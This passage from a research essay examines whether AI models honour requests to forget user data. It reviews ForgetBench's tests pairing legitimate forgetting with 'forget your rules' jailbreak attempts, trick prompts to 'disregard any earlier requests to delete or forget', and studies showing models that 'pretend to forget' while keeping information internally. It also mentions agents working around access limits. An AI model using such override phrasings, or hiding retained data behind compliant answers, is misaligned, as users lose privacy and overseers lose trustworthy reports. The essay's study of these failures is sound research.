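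Programmers can close some of these channels. For example, when someone searches a private database in Duddu and He's prototype, the model reads every record in turn, so the pattern of access doesn't reveal which one matched. But Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks in general from their guarantees.

Permitted outputs can also reveal secrets. Stephenson and colleagues note that news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes during the Second World War, even without technical details. A "yes" to nine weeks tells Ms Keller much less, at most one bit, but she could ask again about ten weeks, or about chemotherapy. An enclave that forgets everything can't count how many questions it has answered, so Ana's own software would have to keep count or approve each question.

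Deletion also removes only the enclave's copy. The hospital and the insurer keep theirs, and Ms Keller may hear about the illness from a colleague. If the machine's owner recorded the encrypted letter and later obtained the key through an attack, the owner could still read the letter after the enclave had erased it.

Even if an agent perfectly deletes what it read, its decision to buy or decline can reveal information. Suppose 30% of studies on a certain diet find that it helps patients like Ana. Her agent inspects the studies before paying, and it buys 90% of those that find a benefit and 10% of those that don't. If it declines a study, the probability that the study found a benefit drops from 30% to about 4.5% (0.03 divided by 0.66). Ana has learned most of the result without paying, although her agent has forgotten the study. An agent that had not read the study could not have given her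 this clue. The Bazaar would hide it better if users saw only the final answer, and not which offers the agent had turned down.

Refusing an inspection can be revealing too. Schlegel and Sun mention unravelling, a classic result in economics in which even people with unfavourable information may have to disclose it because silence looks worse. If most of Ms Keller's staff let an enclave check their medical letters, she might wonder why Ana refused.

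## Does alignment training make forgetting less reliable?

The model's training affects what happens when Ana types "Forget my diagnosis" to an ordinary assistant, but it makes no difference when software erases the hospital's letter. Without alignment training, her request would have little effect, because a model that has only been pretrained just continues text and might respond by inventing her next message. But some of what alignment training teaches a model could work against her request.

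There are three separate claims about how this could happen, and evidence for one says little about the others:

| Claim | How it would happen | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to resist "forget your safety rules" also makes it resist "forget my diagnosis" | The model learns to distrust all requests to forget | Two copies of a model, trained with and without examples of such attacks, where the copy with them obeys fewer legitimate requests |
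| Training changes what a model says while the information stays active inside it | Training rewards acceptable words, whatever the internal state behind them | Internal measurements of one model before and after training, and signs that the remaining information affects later text |
| A model trained to weigh consequences keeps facts it judges important when it writes summaries or notes | Dropping a fact that could matter to the user's health looks harmful | Summaries by one model before and after such training, with important and trivial facts under the same request to omit them |

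### "Forget my diagnosis" and "forget your rules"

People who want a model to misbehave often tell it to forget its instructions, so developers train models to refuse. If a model learned from this training to suspect every request to forget, it would ignore Ana's request too.

ForgetBench, which an unnamed team put online in June 2026, tests both kinds of request. According to ForgetBench's *The right to be forgotten — by a machine* (2026), the testers give a model some information, tell it to forget, and then try to get the information back with rephrased questions, role play and indirect approaches. They also check that the model remains useful. A panel of AI models judges the answers, and no judge comes from the same family as the model it is judging, according to ForgetBench's *Citations & methodology*.

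The published selective-forgetting scores match the harmonic mean of two results,

*S* = 2*FU* / (*F* + *U*),

where *F* measures forgetting and *U* usefulness, each from 0 to 100. A model that forgets nothing scores zero, and so does one that refuses every question.

To test whether a model will drop its safety rules, ForgetBench's testers tell it to forget them, insist that it already has, and then demand a harmful answer as proof. ForgetBench's announcement, *When you tell a model to forget, does it actually forget?* (2026), reports that models kept refusing in 92.9% to 100% of cases. It also gives selective-forgetting scores from 65.5 for Grok 4.20 to 90.6 for GPT-5.5, and concludes that models are better at keeping their rules than at forgetting people's data.

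However, the leaderboard on the same site puts GPT-5.5 last instead of first:

| Model | Selective forgetting (95% confidence interval) | Forgetting alone | Resistance to "forget your rules" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 83.4 (78.1–87.8) | 79.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.4 (74.7–88.7) | 74.8 | 99.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 78.7 (71.3–85.5) | 79.7 | 100.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.5 (71.3–85.1) | 73.9 | 100.0 |
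| Claude Fable 5 | 78.2 (70.6–84.3) | 82.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.8 (44.3–91.3) | 65.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 (66.1–79.0) | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 (56.5–77.4) | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 65.5 (57.2–72.4) | 50.7 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.0 (31.1–83.1) | 50.0 | 92.9 |

At least one of GPT-5.5's two scores must be wrong or out of date. The forgetting test has only 42 items, and GPT-5.5's interval includes almost every other model's score. The team appears not to have published a paper, so all of this is weak evidence.

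If resistance training damaged legitimate forgetting, the most resistant models might be the worst at forgetting. On the leaderboard, however, the two least resistant models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, have the lowest forgetting scores. This is slight evidence against the claim, but the pattern depends on which GPT-5.5 score is right. The forgetting test is also harder, because a model can keep its rules just by refusing, but to forget a password it has to withstand every question that might reveal it. A gap between the two scores therefore isn't evidence that one ability harms the other.

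Comparing finished models cannot show whether alignment training makes forgetting less reliable, even if the scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose that safety training lowers model A's forgetting score from 80 to 70 and raises model B's from 60 to 65. A leaderboard would list only the final scores, so A would rank above B even though training made A's forgetting worse and B's better. The models on a leaderboard also differ in many ways besides alignment training, including size and pretraining data.

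### Training that teaches when to forget

Developers can also train a model to distinguish between requests to forget. In instruction-hierarchy training, the model learns to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and text in a web page or document has no authority. A model that has learned this should forget Ana's diagnosis when she asks, keep its safety rules when she asks it to drop them, and ignore a web page that tells it to forget her wish for privacy.

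The hierarchy can also work against Ana. If the company that runs the assistant instructs it to keep a record of every claim, that instruction outranks hers. The hierarchy also doesn't help when a request to forget and an attempt to undo it have the same rank. One of the trick questions that Xie and colleagues used tells the assistant to disregard any earlier requests to delete or forget. If someone types that into Ana's account, it has the same rank as her request because both are user messages, and a model that normally follows the latest instruction may comply.

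Two experiments trained models directly on related skills and improved them. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues put markers around a word in the prompt to tell the model what to forget. They trained models to reply "forgot" if the answer to a question was the marked word, and to answer normally otherwise. The training minimised

*L* = −Σ log *P*("forgot" | *u*, *q*) − Σ log *P*(*r* | *u*, *q*),

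where *u* is the marked word, *q* the question and *r* the correct answer. The first sum covers questions the model should decline and the second covers questions it should still answer. After training on questions about real authors, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Authors: forgot when it should | Authors: answered when it should | World facts: forgot when it should | World facts: answered when it should |
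|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0% | 80.0% | 92.3% | 42.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100.0% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.0% | 75.0% | 46.2% | 74.4% |

Untrained models given only a plain instruction scored zero in every column. This baseline exaggerates the gain from training, because the models failed even on questions they should have answered, which suggests that they did not use the required format. With five examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B declined 90.0% of the author questions it should have declined but answered only 25.0% of those it should have answered. Compared with the five-example prompt, training mainly taught the model when not to forget. The trained Llama 2 7B still answered fewer than half of the questions it should have on world facts, which were not part of this training.

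These were small models from 2023, and they had to withhold facts learned in training, such as which city has the Eiffel Tower, rather than a letter in the context. The results still show that training can make models obey requests to forget more reliably.

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, worked with information in the context. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those with a higher reward. Each task came with a list of keywords that the answer required and a list that it should not contain. The reward was

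*R* = (required keywords present / all required) − (restricted keywords present / all restricted),

or −1 if the answer had the wrong format. Suppose Ana's letter requires two dates and must not contain her diagnosis or her treatment. A letter with both dates and the diagnosis earns 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5, and one with only the dates earns 1.

The researchers trained on 590 artificial examples and tested the same models before and after:

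| Model | All restricted information left out, before | After | All required information included, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 79.7% | 64.3% | 79.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8% | 89.1% | 67.3% | 82.8% |

The test set had only 73 examples, but the training also helped on PrivacyLens, a separate, human-annotated benchmark of agent actions. Before the training, 52.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's helpful actions on PrivacyLens leaked something sensitive. A prompt that told the model to reason about privacy lowered this to 45.7%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 33.9%. The model's average helpfulness stayed about the same.

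Lan and colleagues tested each model before and after one kind of training, so their results are better evidence about cause than ForgetBench's. But the models had already been through ordinary alignment training, so the experiment does not show the effects of that earlier training. It also measured discretion rather than forgetting, because the researchers never asked the models to forget anything.

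Two of the models tested in the same work were built from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version left out all restricted information in 51.6% of cases, while DeepSeek's version, trained to reason at length, did so in 29.7%. Ordinary training after pretraining can therefore make a large difference. Lan and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's version did worse because it had concentrated on science and code at the expense of other subjects, a cause unrelated to resisting attacks. Their own training raised the two versions to 78.1% and 75.0%, almost closing the gap.

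### What stays active inside the model

Lan and colleagues' reward also shows how training could stop a model from disclosing information without making it forget. The reward checks only whether the final answer contains listed keywords. The model can discuss Ana's lymphoma at length in its reasoning without losing reward, and the prompt even tells it to assess each personal detail there. A letter that mentions crowded rooms and every third Monday would earn the full reward if those phrases were not on the list.

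Takashiro and colleagues examined their trained models with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next word, as if that layer were the last. They marked "Paris" as the word to forget and asked where the Eiffel Tower was. At one point in the prompt, the middle layers predicted "Paris". The word "forgot" appeared only in the last layer, at the end of the prompt. They conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

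Their measurements support this phrase unevenly. They calculated how often the correct answer was the top prediction across the layers. For models whose training adjusted more than the last layer, the score ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 on the author questions and from 0.14 to 0.42 on world facts, so in most layers another word came first. But a low score does not mean that the answer is gone, because models in which only the last layer was trained scored between 0.00 and 0.05, even though that method leaves every earlier layer and any knowledge in it unchanged. "Pretend" also implies an intention, which the logit lens cannot detect.

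Research on unlearning has found a similar gap between a model's words and its internal states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a decoder to turn a model's internal states back into text. After unlearning, the models reproduced almost none of the news articles they were supposed to forget, yet the decoder recovered a significant amount of the wording from several layers. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that in over 74% of cases, reasoning models reconstructed the identity of a well-known "unlearned" person in their written reasoning. Both papers concern knowledge in the weights, and they support the general point that training can change a model's answers while leaving much of the underlying information in place.

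Ana's diagnosis is in the context, so studies of models told to avoid a topic are closer to her case. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the internal state at each token matched the pattern for that word, using the match for other unrelated words as a baseline. The match was stronger when the models were told to think about the word, but in most models it remained above the baseline even when they were told not to.

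In the last layer, the pattern was still above the baseline in the Claude 3 models but had faded in newer ones such as Opus 4.1. Lindsey infers that the pattern had practically no effect on the newer models' output. That is plausible when a model only copies a sentence. But when it composes a letter, attention can carry information from the middle layers of earlier tokens to later ones, so a pattern could influence the text even if it never reaches the last layer.

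Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B write descriptions under five conditions, which included banning a concept by name, banning it by description and, as a control, not mentioning it. Under the bans, the model never used the forbidden words, compared with 10.0% of the time in the control. Yet a probe could still detect the banned concept in the model's internal state, less clearly than when the prompt had asked for it but much more clearly than in the control.

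Part of that result is unsurprising because some of the measurements averaged the internal state over the whole prompt, including the forbidden word itself. At the last token alone, the difference from the control peaked in the third layer and shrank in deeper ones.

The ban also left a faint trace in the texts. When told not to mention self-harm, for instance, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The texts' similarity in meaning to the forbidden concept was 0.012 higher than in the control, with a paired effect size of 0.23. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the text written under a ban would be closer to the forbidden concept in about 59% of pairs, where 50% would mean no effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati note that their evidence is correlational, so the pattern the probe detected may not have caused the shift.

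*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with the instruction "do not mention X" followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The forbidden word was most likely soon after the instruction, and filler on a related subject made the effect stronger. But a word that has just appeared in a text often becomes more likely whatever the text says about it, so mentioning the word may explain more of the effect than forbidding it does. Some of the models had only pretraining and others also had alignment training, but the two groups came from different families, so the effect of alignment training is again unknown.

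None of these studies compares a pretrained model with its own aligned version on suppression. Lindsey came closest by also testing "helpful-only" variants, which shared a pretrained model with the commercial versions but had been trained to avoid refusals. The variants of older models did better on some tasks in which models reported on their internal states, so alignment training can affect such results. But this comparison is between two kinds of alignment training.

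A model told to forget a secret may also reveal it when someone asks directly about the instruction. When Yao and colleagues told agents to forget a value and later asked, "What were you told to forget?", the agents revealed it in 87% to 100% of cases. Training for helpfulness and honesty could contribute to this, because a full and truthful answer includes the secret, but resistance to attacks would not explain it.

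### Facts that seem too important to drop

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to forget her illness and later plans a trip that requires vaccinations. Doctors generally advise against live vaccines during chemotherapy. A model trained to weigh the consequences of its actions might therefore keep "no live vaccines" in its notes for her safety, despite her request. If it later consulted those notes while writing to her employer, the line would strongly suggest that she was ill.

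There is little evidence that models fail to forget facts because they judge them important to the user. Compaction summaries tend to keep specific details, but the default prompts include instructions to do so. ForgetBench has 19 scenarios in which an agent should remove information from its own files and memory while finishing a task. Scores ranged from 60.0 for Claude Fable 5 to 96.3 for Claude Opus 4.7. The published scores do not distinguish important information from trivial details, so a low score could come from carelessness. Some agents have worked around limits on their access or communication, but that does not show that they would keep a fact because they judged it important to the user.

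A direct test would give the model pairs of facts of equal length, such as a drug allergy and a preference for aisle seats, and ask it to leave both out of a summary. If it kept the allergy more often, a likely reason would be that the allergy matters more. Attributing the difference to alignment training would also require showing that the difference grew after that training.

### Removal does not depend on training

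Let *s* be the hospital's letter, *x* the rest of the context and θ the model's weights. If Ana tells the model to forget, the probability of a reply *y* is

*P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *s*, "forget *s*"),

and training decides how much *s* affects it. If the harness deletes the letter, the probability is

*P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*).

The letter no longer appears in the formula, so it cannot influence the reply as long as *x* contains no derived copy and nobody trained the model on the letter. This holds however else the developer trained the model.

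With a summary, the model's training matters again, because the model writes the summary *z* = *S*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *s*) before replying with probability *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *z*). A new version of the model may keep facts that the old one dropped, even if the harness and the prompt stay the same. A developer who relies on summaries to leave out health information should test them again after every change of model.

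Yao and colleagues' experiments show this difference. When they replayed only the affected steps without the revoked preference, the agent avoided the provider in 32% of episodes, the same rate as a restarted agent. In their tests with secret values, an agent treated this way revealed nothing in response to any of their questions. When they redacted only the original message and left the agent's later text alone, it avoided the provider in 80% of episodes, and questions recovered the secret values from its paraphrases in 73% to 97% of cases.

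Removing information has a drawback for alignment, because a model can assess only what it receives. In teams where each agent had a piece of a harmful task, the agents sometimes failed to detect the task's purpose.

### The deciding experiment

By November 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that runs the same forgetting tests on one model before and after each stage of alignment training. Such a study could work as follows:

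1. Save a copy of one pretrained model, and another after each stage of training, such as instruction tuning, safety training and reinforcement learning on long tasks.
2. For the safety stage, train two copies from the same starting point. One receives examples of "forget your rules" with refusals, and the other receives the same number of unrelated examples. Without the second copy, any change could be due to the extra training in general.
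3. Give every copy the same conversations in three versions. In one, Ana reveals her diagnosis and asks the model to forget it. In another, small talk replaces the request. In the third, she never mentions the diagnosis, which provides the unexposed control.
4. Ask direct and trick questions, have each copy write letters and summaries, and examine its internal states with a probe trained separately for that copy.

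For each copy, the researchers could calculate how much of the information's effect survives the request:

remaining share = (*A*<sub>forget</sub> − *A*<sub>never</sub>) / (*A*<sub>told</sub> − *A*<sub>never</sub>).

*A* is how often someone recovers the diagnosis from the model's answers, and the subscripts refer to the three versions. In a made-up example with rates of 22% after a request to forget, 2% in the control and 82% without a request, the remaining share is 25%.

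As in Xie and colleagues' test, the version with small talk shows whether the model detected the diagnosis. This matters because later copies of the model may be better than earlier ones at finding facts in long conversations.

Each claim predicts a different result. If resisting attacks harms legitimate forgetting, the remaining share should be higher in the copy trained on "forget your rules" than in its twin. If training only stops the model from stating the information, the share should fall in the answers but not in the probe's readings. Finding out whether what the probe detects affects the model's output would then require a further intervention, such as removing the pattern from the internal state and checking whether the letters change. If the model protects important facts, its summaries should keep more allergies than seat preferences, and the gap should widen with training.

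The pretrained copy is the hardest to test because it does not reliably follow requests. Researchers could instead put examples of successful forgetting in its prompt, or compare the probabilities it gives to "lymphoma" and "asthma". The instruction-tuned copy is a fairer baseline for measuring whether a model obeys requests to forget.

The study would also have to be much larger than ForgetBench. Detecting a rise in leakage from 25% to 35% with 80% probability takes about 330 conversations per copy, by the usual formula for independent samples.
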